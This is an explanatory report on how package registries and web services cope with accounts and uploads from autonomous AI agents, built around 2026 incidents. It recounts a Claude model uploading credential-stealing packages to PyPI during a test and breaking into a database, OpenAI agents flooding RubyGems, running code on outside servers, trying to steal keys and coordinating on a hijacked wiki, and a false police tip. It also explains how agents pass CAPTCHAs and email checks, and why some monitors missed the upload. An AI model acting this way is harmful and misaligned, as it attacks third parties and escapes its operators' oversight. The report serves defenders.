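# How registries, code hosts and web services handle accounts and uploads made by autonomous AI agents

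## How open publishing works, and what changes when the publisher is an AI agent

A package registry is a public service where programmers publish packages, which are bundles of reusable code, for others to install. A modern application may contain hundreds of them. Most registries serve one programming language: PyPI is for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby. Together, the registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations that run them. Code hosts such as GitHub store source code and manage the changes that people propose to it.

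Almost anyone can open an account on these services and publish. In 2026 some publishers were autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out many steps toward a task without a person approving each one. A Claude model that Anthropic was testing uploaded a malicious package, one built to harm whoever installs or processes it, to the PyPI registry without the registry's permission. In May a swarm of agents sent more than 2,000 packages to another registry, RubyGems, in two days, also without permission. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the swarm to OpenAI.

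### From an account to running code

*Packaging Python Projects*, the official beginners' tutorial in the Python Packaging User Guide, explains how to publish a package on PyPI. A publisher registers an account and confirms an email address. PyPI also requires a second login factor, such as a USB key or a code from a phone app, according to its *Common questions* page. The publisher then creates an API token, a secret string that a program uses in place of a password. A token can cover every project on the account or only one. PyPI accepts uploads from anyone who holds a valid token, so a script, a build server or an AI agent can publish with it as the owner would.

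Next the package needs a name. Names go to whoever asks first, but PyPI rejects any that clash with Python's own modules, are too close to an existing project's name, or are banned by its administrators. One command then uploads the files to PyPI, after which anyone can install them. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

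To install a package, a user types a command with the package's name. The installer fetches that package, its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. Code from any of them may run before the user has opened any files. A Python package can arrive ready-built or as source code. If it arrives as source code, the installer has to run a build program on the user's machine, and the package specifies which program to use and how.

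Until July 2026, the JavaScript package manager npm let every package, including indirect dependencies, run any script during installation. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that very few packages need this. The attacker who tampered with the popular package axios used this feature by making the altered release pull in a second package, whose install script installed a remote-control program. The rival installers pnpm and Bun had already blocked such scripts by default. npm followed with version 12, which runs install scripts only if the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change blocks install-script attacks for most users, but a package's code still runs once the user's program loads it.

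Uploaded packages can put automated services at risk as well as ordinary users. Mirrors, security scanners and documentation sites fetch new packages automatically, and some also process them. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents in the RubyGems incident got code to run on RubyDoc.info, which builds documentation for Ruby packages.

### Why registries are open, and who runs them

The large registries don't require proof of identity or inspect each newcomer's work, partly on principle. Their operators wrote in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) that they created these systems to distribute open, community-driven software, and OpenSSF describes free access for individuals as part of the registries' mission.

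Money is the other reason. GitHub supports npm, and the company Sonatype supports Maven Central, a registry for Java. Non-profits run others, including PyPI (the Python Software Foundation) and RubyGems (Ruby Central), on donations, grants and donated computing. PyPI describes its site as "mostly maintained by volunteers". According to Hopper's *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (2026), PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, who sorts abuse reports with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. RubyGems also has a small team. *Auditing the Ruby ecosystem's central package repository*, an account of a 2024 review by the security firm Trail of Bits, accepts that such a team cannot always follow standard advice, such as having two people approve each change to the live system.

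With that staffing, there are too many new projects to review before publication. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 360 a day, and by May 2026 OpenSSF put the rate at nearly 900 a day. At that rate, spending ten minutes on each would take about 150 hours a day, or some nineteen full-time shifts, not counting new versions of existing packages.

PyPI therefore publishes first and investigates afterwards. In 2025 its team dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but these times don't include the period before somebody files a report. In July 2025 attackers tricked a maintainer into logging in on a fake site, then published two malicious releases of the package num2words. According to Hopper, the releases were on PyPI for hours before anyone reported them.

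### Abusing a name

An installer takes a package name and fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. Most of the standard tricks exploit this, and none requires breaking into anything.

Typosquatting means registering a name one or two keystrokes away from that of a well-known package and waiting for somebody to mistype. PyPI now flags likely cases when a publisher creates a project. Its administrators have also banned some names. One is "requirements.txt", because users who mean to install from a file of that name often leave out part of the command.

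Dependency confusion targets organisations that use private packages. An outsider publishes a package on the public registry with the same name as a private one but a higher version number, and the organisation's installer picks the public copy. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains the flaw for PHP's registry. Willison (2021) noted that the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique that year after using it on Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, and earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. Leaked source code can also show outsiders which private names to claim. When the code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked in 2026, someone with a disposable email address claimed two of its internal package names on npm within a day or two, PiunikaWeb reported. Both packages were empty stubs at the time, but the owner of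 a name can add harmful code in a later version.

Someone can also register a name that documents or AI models already mention but nobody has claimed. Registering a name that an AI model made up is called slopsquatting. Churilov had five 2026 models write nearly 200,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Actual abuse looks much rarer, because only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Still, at least 23 names that the models suggested had carried malware that the registries later removed.

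In a case from January 2026, Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traced the invented package name "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real tools' names, to a batch of AI-written skills, which are instruction files for agents. People had copied the name into 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered an empty package under the name, and after the usual first-day burst it still got one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. In the PyPI incident, the Claude model published a package rather than installing one. According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, it found a document that told developers to install a package nobody had registered, and it registered the package itself.

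### Four kinds of agent publisher

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. Operators want different things from the agents that publish for them, so a registry that treats all these agents alike will choose the wrong defence for some.

A criminal who uses an agent to upload a malicious package intends the harm and hides, so writing to the account's owner achieves nothing. The registry has to find the package, remove it and limit how many people install it in the meantime. OpenSSF says attackers already use AI to produce new and harder-to-detect attacks more quickly. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of agent skills the security company ESET blocked as malicious in public repositories rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. That figure measures the supply of malicious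 tools, so a registry can't use it to estimate how many of its uploads come from criminals' agents.

When an agent strays from a test or task, its operator would stop it if they knew. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found the upload later, when it searched about 141,000 records of test runs. In such cases, the most useful defences are isolation and monitoring by the operator, and a way for a registry to reach the operator quickly.

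Other agents flood a service with junk. If each package is harmless, a malware scanner has nothing to find, but the flood still uses up storage and staff time. Limits on volume help, though a per-account cap is less effective when the uploads are spread across many accounts. In 2025 a single account pushed more than 150,000 packages in days, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*, and a per-account cap would have stopped that. The RubyGems flood came through many accounts, and the registry closed sign-ups for four days.

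Some agents work openly for users who have permitted it. Blocking them would punish legitimate work, and the registry mainly needs to know who is responsible for each agent and to limit what it can do. Software has published on people's behalf for years. Code hosts have machine accounts, which are used by software, with a named person or organisation responsible for them. More than 20% of file uploads to PyPI in 2025 came through trusted publishing, in which an automated build workflow receives a short-lived credential instead of using a stored token. An automated upload is therefore weak evidence of abuse.

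During an incident, the registry may not know which kind it faces. During the RubyGems flood, Maciej Mensfeld of the registry's security team described a "major malicious attack". Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, called the same events a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", as Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* reported. Four months later, Kitts and colleagues concluded that the packages came from agents looking up information on the web, some of which had also tried to steal users' credentials. A registry has to base its first response on what the packages and accounts look like, before anybody knows the motive.

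### What agents change

PyPI says it requires a confirmed email address so that its administrators can reach a maintainer, and to make it harder to create accounts in bulk automatically. Both reasons are weaker when the account holder is an AI agent.

Opening an account used to take a person's time and attention, and each extra check took more. An agent uses only computing time. In the PyPI incident, the Claude model failed several times to get an email address but kept trying until it succeeded, where many people would have lost interest. This matters most for checks that deter people only by being tedious.

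Many agents can also work at once. Registries that set limits per account assume that accounts correspond roughly to people. Someone can evade these limits by controlling many accounts that look independent, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. Agents can produce the same effect unintentionally if an operator starts many copies on similar tasks and each copy opens its own accounts. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, describes publishing as moving from developer scale to machine scale.

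Human spammers already used bots and throwaway addresses, so the change in cost and numbers is one of degree. The bigger change is that there may be no person behind the account for a ban to deter. Bans work on people who value their reputation or fear prosecution, but an agent whose run has ended cannot read a warning, and its operator may not know that the account exists. In the RubyGems case, four months passed before outsiders publicly named a likely operator. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, complained that OpenAI had reportedly not told the registry of its part by then. He could not say whether the company had failed to find the episode in its own logs or had found it and not disclosed it.

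### Where a platform can act

OpenSSF lists the jobs involved in running a registry, including managing publishers' identities, protecting names, validating packages and removing harmful ones. It acknowledges that no registry does everything on the list in depth. A platform can act at seven stages along the path of an upload.

| Stage | What the platform can control | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Who opens an account, and how many accounts open at once | PyPI refuses registrations from certain email domains with a record of abuse |
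| Credentials | What a token can do and how long it lasts | PyPI lets owners restrict a token to one project |
| Name | Which names a newcomer can claim | PyPI flags likely typosquatting when a publisher creates a project |
| Upload | Volume, file format, human approval | From about January 2027, npm tokens that skip the second login factor will only be able to stage a release for a person to approve, GitHub expects |
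| Between upload and installation | Scanning, delay, quarantine | PyPI can make a suspect project impossible to install until an administrator has reviewed it |
| Installation | Which code runs, and how new a package may be | GitHub switched off install scripts by default in npm 12 |
| Aftermath | Removal, suspension, tracing the operator | RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages in May 2026, according to Kitts and colleagues |

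Code hosts have much the same stages, except that a maintainer's decision to accept a change often takes the place of installation.

At sign-up, a registry can check little more than an email address and a network connection, and a strict rule at that stage turns away many honest newcomers. After the upload, it can examine the code itself, but copies are already spreading. According to Eriksen, a new npm package that nobody wants normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, nearly all by mirrors and scanners.

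## What agents have published without permission on PyPI, RubyGems and open websites

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a package on PyPI on 18 July 2026, and security scanners were the first to install it. The package ran on 15 computers, and Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model still got into a live database at one of those companies.

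### Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI

The model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, had set up a fictional company as the target. Anthropic wrongly told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, and did not limit where it could look for the flag. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic also ran the model without the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its released products.

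Anthropic later published the record of the run, which covers about 1,880 numbered actions. By action 30 the model had reached the real internet, using credentials it found inside the exercise. By action 69 it had decided to register the unclaimed package name from the exercise's developer instructions, add malicious code and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the test's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible.

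Carrying out the plan took most of the session because the model had trouble getting an account. PyPI requires an email address, and the model needed a phone number to get one. It looked for a free phone-number service, then for money to pay for one, trying credentials for payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. None of this worked. Eventually it found a free provider of disposable email addresses that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published the package at around action 1,400, some 1,300 actions after deciding to do so.

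The package gathered passwords, keys and other settings from each computer that installed it, according to OSV's *MAL 2026 10779*, an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. One security company's scanner exposed the company's credentials this way, and the model used them to enter the database. It then began preparing another malicious package, but the session ran out of time before it finished.

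### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. It covered the upload and two other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company judged all three to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test) than a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). In its view, the models attacked real systems because Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and they believed it, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic added that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what it believed.

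In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Gooding (2026) reported the change on 10 September in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

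The record supports the revision. At action 81, the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation. To test whether the model could interpret such signs correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly stated that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

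Anthropic also edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the record, then restarted it from there. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real network shortly before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic edited a network tool's output to state bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped uploading by the original route, though it still looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of the replays.

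These replays suggest that an agent can recognise a registry's sign-up check as genuine and still keep going. A notice saying that the service is real might be more likely to stop it, but Anthropic tested a line of tool output, not a notice on a registry's own pages. The effect of such a notice could also fade. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave outside systems alone, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

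All these percentages are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers, and the replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to examine these incidents, and Anthropic plans a separate assessment of an incident involving the same model that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

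In a simulated version of the test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. When Anthropic tried its monitoring tools on the old record, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI upload because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too. A registry therefore can't assume that an operator who monitors its agents will know about an upload and get in touch.

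### How long the package was up, and who caught it

The package was named mlflow-ui, which resembles mlflow, the name of a widely used machine-learning tool. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, used PyPI's public change log to find that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication. In July Anthropic wrote that the package had been available for "roughly one hour", and in September it wrote that PyPI had removed the package within an hour.

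These timings are consistent if they end at different events. Quarantine comes before removal, so Anthropic's one-hour figure probably runs until the package was removed. The 18 minutes to quarantine are a better measure of the danger to users, because after that nobody could install the package from PyPI in the normal way.

The model published three versions of one package, mlflow-ui, on PyPI. Anthropic's July account mentioned only a package, while its September account counts the three versions. OffSeq's *mlflow-ui (PyPI) · Malicious Code* links to versions 2.7.1 and 2.7.2, and Hacktron's *mlflow-ui@2.7.3* covers version 2.7.3. The model was also preparing another package, which never appeared.

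Hakan also found 19 downloads that day by pip, Python's standard installer, while Anthropic counted 15 computers. The difference may arise because a computer that fetched two versions would count as two downloads. The real mlflow had about 778,000 downloads on the same day. Hakan calculates that if 1% of those users had installed the wrong package, the model would have collected about 7,800 sets of credentials. The 1% is illustrative. Anthropic found that all 15 installations were by scanners, which suggests that no ordinary user installed the wrong package in those 18 minutes.

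Accounts differ on who caught the package. Anthropic credited PyPI's own security systems with removing it automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the malware and warning of it. Both can be right, because an outside report could have triggered the quarantine.

PyPI quarantined the package before Anthropic knew it existed. The quarantine stopped new installations but did not affect credentials the model already held. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic found the upload on 24 July, six days after it was published, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. None of those organisations had detected the break-ins.

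Anthropic's first search also missed a set of test runs, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

### The RubyGems flood

Kitts and colleagues date the first agent upload to RubyGems to 5 May 2026. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. They could open many accounts because they had found a way past the registry's email confirmation. RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May and reopened them on 16 May. Adlam points out in *RubyGems May Attack* that people with existing accounts could install and publish packages throughout.

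RubyGems planned to keep sign-ups closed until it had tightened its limits on account creation and set up a web application firewall, which filters hostile traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. Cybersecurity Help reported that RubyGems announced on 13 May that the attack had stopped after the registry found and removed the bot accounts. Because RubyGems closed sign-ups and removed accounts at almost the same time, it's unclear how much either step would have achieved alone. The two steps complement each other, since closing sign-ups keeps an agent from replacing its removed accounts but doesn't stop existing accounts from publishing.

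The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May, after sign-ups reopened, and another 83 on 18 June. The tighter limits may have kept these batches small, or fewer agents may have been at work. Limits meant to stop thousands of uploads may not stop a batch of 83.

In May nobody could explain the packages. Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* treated the flood as an attack on the registry's engineers. The security company Socket found that many packages contained pages from the public websites of three London councils (Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth). It suggested the packages might be spam, an experimental worm, a test of how to abuse a registry, or a web scraper using RubyGems for storage.

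The scraper was the closest guess. The agents got RubyDoc.info to run code that fetched council pages and published them on RubyGems inside another package. Willison quotes a comment in which one agent called its code a "malicious crawler".

Kitts and colleagues had only the packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they don't know why the agents chose such a roundabout way to read public pages. Most likely, the agents had a question to answer and could not open the pages directly. OpenAI later said that its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet, which is consistent with this explanation.

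The packages that tried to steal other users' publishing keys relied on a caching flaw on the RubyGems server, which the registry fixed on 9 July. Adlam cites an analysis by the Ruby developer Aaron Patterson, who found that the packages' code used a key already inside the package if it failed to obtain another. A successful upload after such an attempt therefore does not prove that a key was stolen.

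### How many packages there were

Published counts of the packages in the RubyGems flood range from just over a hundred to tens of thousands, largely because people counted different things at different times. Maciej Mensfeld of RubyGems reported early on that the registry had removed more than 120 malicious packages. Socket's count of more than 150 covers only the cluster that scraped council websites, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). RubyGems' own count of more than 500 covers the packages it classed as malicious and removed.

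Kitts and colleagues counted more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May, including harmless tests and junk. Their count is the best measure of how much the agents did, while the registry's figure better shows how much of it the staff judged dangerous. A claim of tens of thousands of uploads also circulated while sign-ups were closed. That is at least ten times what the researchers found in the public record, so it probably includes failed attempts or uploads that left no public trace, and like the other two figures it is not a count of victims.

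### What OpenAI and Ruby Central have said

Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, responded the same day with a post by Colby Swandale, *An update on the May spam-publishing campaign on rubygems.org*. According to Adlam, Swandale wrote that RubyGems could not establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and had found no sign in its investigation that the attempts to steal keys succeeded.

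OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". OpenAI promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents do during training and testing.

The agents ran code on another organisation's servers and tried to take other people's keys, so "benign" fits only the questions they were apparently trying to answer. In the statement that Muncaster quotes, OpenAI addresses neither action. OpenAI had reportedly not told RubyGems that it was involved, so when RubyGems chose its response in May, it did not know there was a company it could ask to stop the agents.

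### A wiki and a police tip line

Agents have also posted on sites where publishing requires even less than it does on a registry. In May 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a little-known German wiki, and used it as a message board. While working on timed web-lookup tasks, they asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions, The Hacker News reported. Kitts and colleagues saw the first attempt to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the RubyGems flood began. Three of the RubyGems researchers and a fourth author made the episode public in a report in early September. According to Willison, OpenAI has confirmed that these agents were also its own.

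Together, the posts gave the agents a place to co-operate that their operator had not provided. This matters even if no single post was harmful, and a filter that checks each edit for malware or advertising would flag few of them.

In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a single false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on a number of real websites, some of them run by government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false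 tip can waste investigators' time even if it contains no harmful code, but a tip site has good reason not to demand proof of identity, since that would put off genuine witnesses.

Nobody has reported an operator intervening while any of these agents was still working, and only the platforms' own checks made a difference.

| Case | What slowed the agent | What failed | What ended the episode | Who noticed |
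|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 on PyPI, July 2026 | The need for a confirmed email address | The list of blocked email domains | Quarantine stopped the package; the agent worked on until its session timed out | PyPI's systems and, by one account, an expert in Vienna; Anthropic six days later |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems, May and June 2026 | No check known before RubyGems closed sign-ups | Email confirmation | Closed sign-ups and the removal of accounts ended the May flood; what ended the June uploads is unclear | RubyGems' staff during the flood; outside researchers recognised the agents later |
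| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, May 2026 | No check known | Open editing | Unclear | Outside researchers, who reported it in September |
| Haiku 4.5 on a police tip site, July 2026 | No check known | The open submission form | The tip landed in spam | Anthropic, which took about two months to detect and report it |

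## Checks at sign-up: email, phone numbers, CAPTCHAs, rate limits and closing registration

Claude Mythos 5 had trouble getting an email address, which delayed its upload to PyPI for most of its session. Sign-up checks, the requirements a service sets for opening an account, work by adding this kind of delay and effort. They also burden honest newcomers, and a stricter check can add to that burden while barely hindering an abuser.

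In a simple model, opening accounts for profit is worthwhile as long as V > C, where V is what the abuser expects to gain from one account before the service removes it, and C is the price of everything the abuser must buy to open it. A check deters this abuser when it raises C to at least V.

V is roughly the gain per day multiplied by the number of days the account stays open. C is the price of each input divided by the share of purchases that work. If only half the phone numbers on sale pass the check, the abuser has to buy two on average to get one that works, which doubles the price. A service can raise C with a stricter check, or lower V by removing bad accounts sooner.

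Agents that stray from a task fit this model less well, because they aren't trying to make money and may have none to spend. A price of eight cents can stop an agent with no money as effectively as eight dollars, unless the agent finds a free substitute.

### Confirmed email addresses

PyPI began requiring a verified email address for new projects after a wave of spam in February 2018, according to Python Infrastructure's status log *Spam on PyPI* (2018). Verification takes an honest newcomer a minute or so and an abuser little more effort, since mailboxes are free. The check therefore prevents abuse only as well as the least strict email provider that the registry accepts. For this reason, PyPI refuses addresses from a public list of disposable-email domains and from a second list that its administrators extend when they discover abuse.

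PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) describes blocking email domains as one of the administrators' most effective measures, with "one major exception". Abusers were using addresses from a mainstream provider, some of them apparently bought from bot farms that open mailboxes in bulk. On the day of the post, a campaign published more than 160 projects from accounts with outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses. PyPI barred new accounts from using either domain, which also turned away legitimate new users. PyPI said it hoped the ban would not be permanent.

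In 2025 PyPI barred registrations from another email domain, inbox.ru, after someone used it to open 254 accounts in June and published 1,525 empty projects from them (PyPI, *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, 2025). The administrators suspected a rehearsal for an attack. The company that owns inbox.ru then told PyPI that its own security team had opened the accounts "to prevent possible abuse of external libraries for attacks on our systems". The company apologised and stopped the practice, and PyPI lifted the ban (PyPI, *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up*, 2025).

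The operator came forward because the ban hurt its customers. A similar ban would not put that pressure on a company whose agents use someone else's email service.

In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 used a disposable email provider that was on neither of PyPI's lists, and the agents on RubyGems got past email confirmation through a flaw that the registry's security team has since patched.

### Phone numbers

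To verify a phone number, a service texts a code that the new user must type in. This is easy for anyone who has a phone and is willing to share the number. Abusers can buy the codes from vendors that run banks of SIM cards. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in Science in December 2025, introduced an index of these vendors' prices, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

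Prices vary widely by country. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs of getting past phone checks were "absolutely trivial".

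If PyPI had also required a phone number for each of the 254 accounts in the inbox.ru campaign, the numbers would have cost about $66 at the American price, or four cents for each of the 1,525 projects. At the Japanese price, they would have cost about $1,250, or 82 cents a project. But an abuser can choose the cheapest country that the registry accepts, and at the Russian price the numbers would have cost about $20.

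Failed attempts raise these figures. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the buyer pays for failures, a 21% success rate raises the $66 to about $314. Much of the difference comes from the kind of number, because many platforms now recognise and reject cheap virtual numbers. A registry that did the same would raise abusers' costs without charging honest newcomers, but it would also turn away honest newcomers who use virtual numbers.

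All these prices are averages across many platforms. The price for a registry might be lower, because vendors recover the cost of a SIM card by selling its number for use on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then sell the same number for hundreds of less popular services. Laws can also change the market. Vendors stopped selling numbers registered in Russia in September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and the United Kingdom outlawed SIM farms in April 2025.

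Removing accounts quickly can do more than raising the price. PyPI's administrators learned of the inbox.ru campaign on 8 July, twelve days after its first projects appeared, but PyPI quarantined Mythos 5's package within 18 minutes. If an account's value grew steadily with time, cutting its life from twelve days to 18 minutes would reduce V almost a thousandfold, while going from the Russian to the Japanese price raises C about sixtyfold. Real gains don't accumulate so evenly, but the gap between the two effects is large.

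A phone check can be much more effective against an agent with no money than the price of a phone number suggests. Mythos 5 never managed to get a number. It could publish only because PyPI didn't require one and it found an email provider that didn't either.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AI models have quickly narrowed that difference. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 types of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and every AI agent scored far lower. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and the best one solved 90%. The table gives the success rates of the three strongest agents.

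| Test condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distracting content | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Correct answer and plausible mouse movements or clicks (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Older CAPTCHAs that ask the user to copy distorted text are now nearly useless against the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all solved every one. Checking how the agent reached its answer made the biggest difference. On the same eight types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when the test also examined its actions.

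These figures probably understate what agents can do now, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. They could also overstate how well agents would do against commercial services, because Song and colleagues did not reproduce all the bot detection those services use. They tested only agents, so their results don't show how many honest people the stricter checks would reject.

A low success rate among agents gives little protection if a service allows unlimited attempts. An agent that passes 45% of the time needs just over two attempts on average, assuming each attempt is independent. A service therefore has to limit failed attempts while allowing for honest people who need a second try. Humans had a 93.3% success rate in *Open CaptchaWorld*, which suggests that about one human attempt in fifteen fails.

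CAPTCHAs still stop cruder bots, as PyPI found when it went without one. In 2018 PyPI replaced reCAPTCHA, a widely used CAPTCHA service, with a weaker check because people in China could not load it. Bots got through and signed up with strangers' email addresses, so that PyPI's confirmation messages cluttered the victims' inboxes. Enough recipients complained that the email provider suspended PyPI's account for four hours in March 2023, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI Emails Not Sending* (2023). PyPI restored reCAPTCHA the same day.

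### Limits per network address, and firewalls

A rate limit caps how many times someone can do something in a given period. Most honest newcomers never notice one, because they open a single account. A registry usually counts requests by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. It can't set the cap very low, because everyone in a university or office may share one address.

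RubyGems' published limits allow 100 sign-up requests per IP address every ten minutes, and 400 package uploads an hour. It's unclear whether these figures reflect the tightening that RubyGems announced during the May flood.

Neither limit would necessarily have stopped the campaigns described so far. The busiest burst of inbox.ru sign-ups was 207 accounts in four hours, or about nine every ten minutes. Even if they all came from one address, that is less than a tenth of the rate RubyGems allows. The 2,000 or so packages that agents sent to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May averaged about 42 an hour over the two days, also far below the cap, though the uploads may have come in faster bursts. Using several addresses would lower the rate per address further.

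Per-account limits have a similar weakness. The inbox.ru accounts published an average of six projects each, which is a plausible number for an enthusiastic new user.

A registry could instead count sign-ups by email domain and alert its staff when one domain suddenly becomes popular. The 207 inbox.ru accounts appeared two days before the first upload, so such an alert might have given PyPI's administrators time to act. A few hundred extra sign-ups would be harder to spot if they came from a very large provider such as Outlook.

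During the May flood, RubyGems arranged a web application firewall from the network company Fastly, according to IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026), which preserves the registry's status notices. It blocks requests that match certain patterns, such as those typical of a known attack or coming from a suspicious network. Firewalls suit floods of similar requests, and RubyGems initially described its flood as a "DDoS attack", an attempt to overwhelm a site with traffic. They are less suited to stopping an agent that opens one account through an ordinary browser, because its requests look much like a person's. Stricter rules would also block more honest users, especially those who share a network with an abuser.

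### Deposits and waiting periods

A registry could ask each new publisher for a small deposit and refund it after a period of good behaviour. In the cost model, this adds the full deposit to C for each account the registry removes, while honest publishers get their money back. A $10 deposit would have put $2,540 at risk in the inbox.ru campaign, far more than the phone numbers would have cost.

PyPI and RubyGems let individuals publish for free, so nobody has measured how well a deposit would work there. A deposit would require staff to handle payments and disputes, and it would exclude people who cannot pay online. It could also push a reckless agent towards worse behaviour, such as searching for usable payment credentials, as Mythos 5 did.

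Under a waiting period, which costs no money, the registry opens an account at once but doesn't accept its first package until some days later. Direct evidence is lacking, but the dates of the inbox.ru campaign suggest how a wait might work. Its operator opened 47 accounts by 11 June and the other 207 on 24 June, then began publishing on 26 June. A week's wait would have held back the 207 newer accounts until July but not the 47 older ones, and a one-day wait would have delayed none of them.

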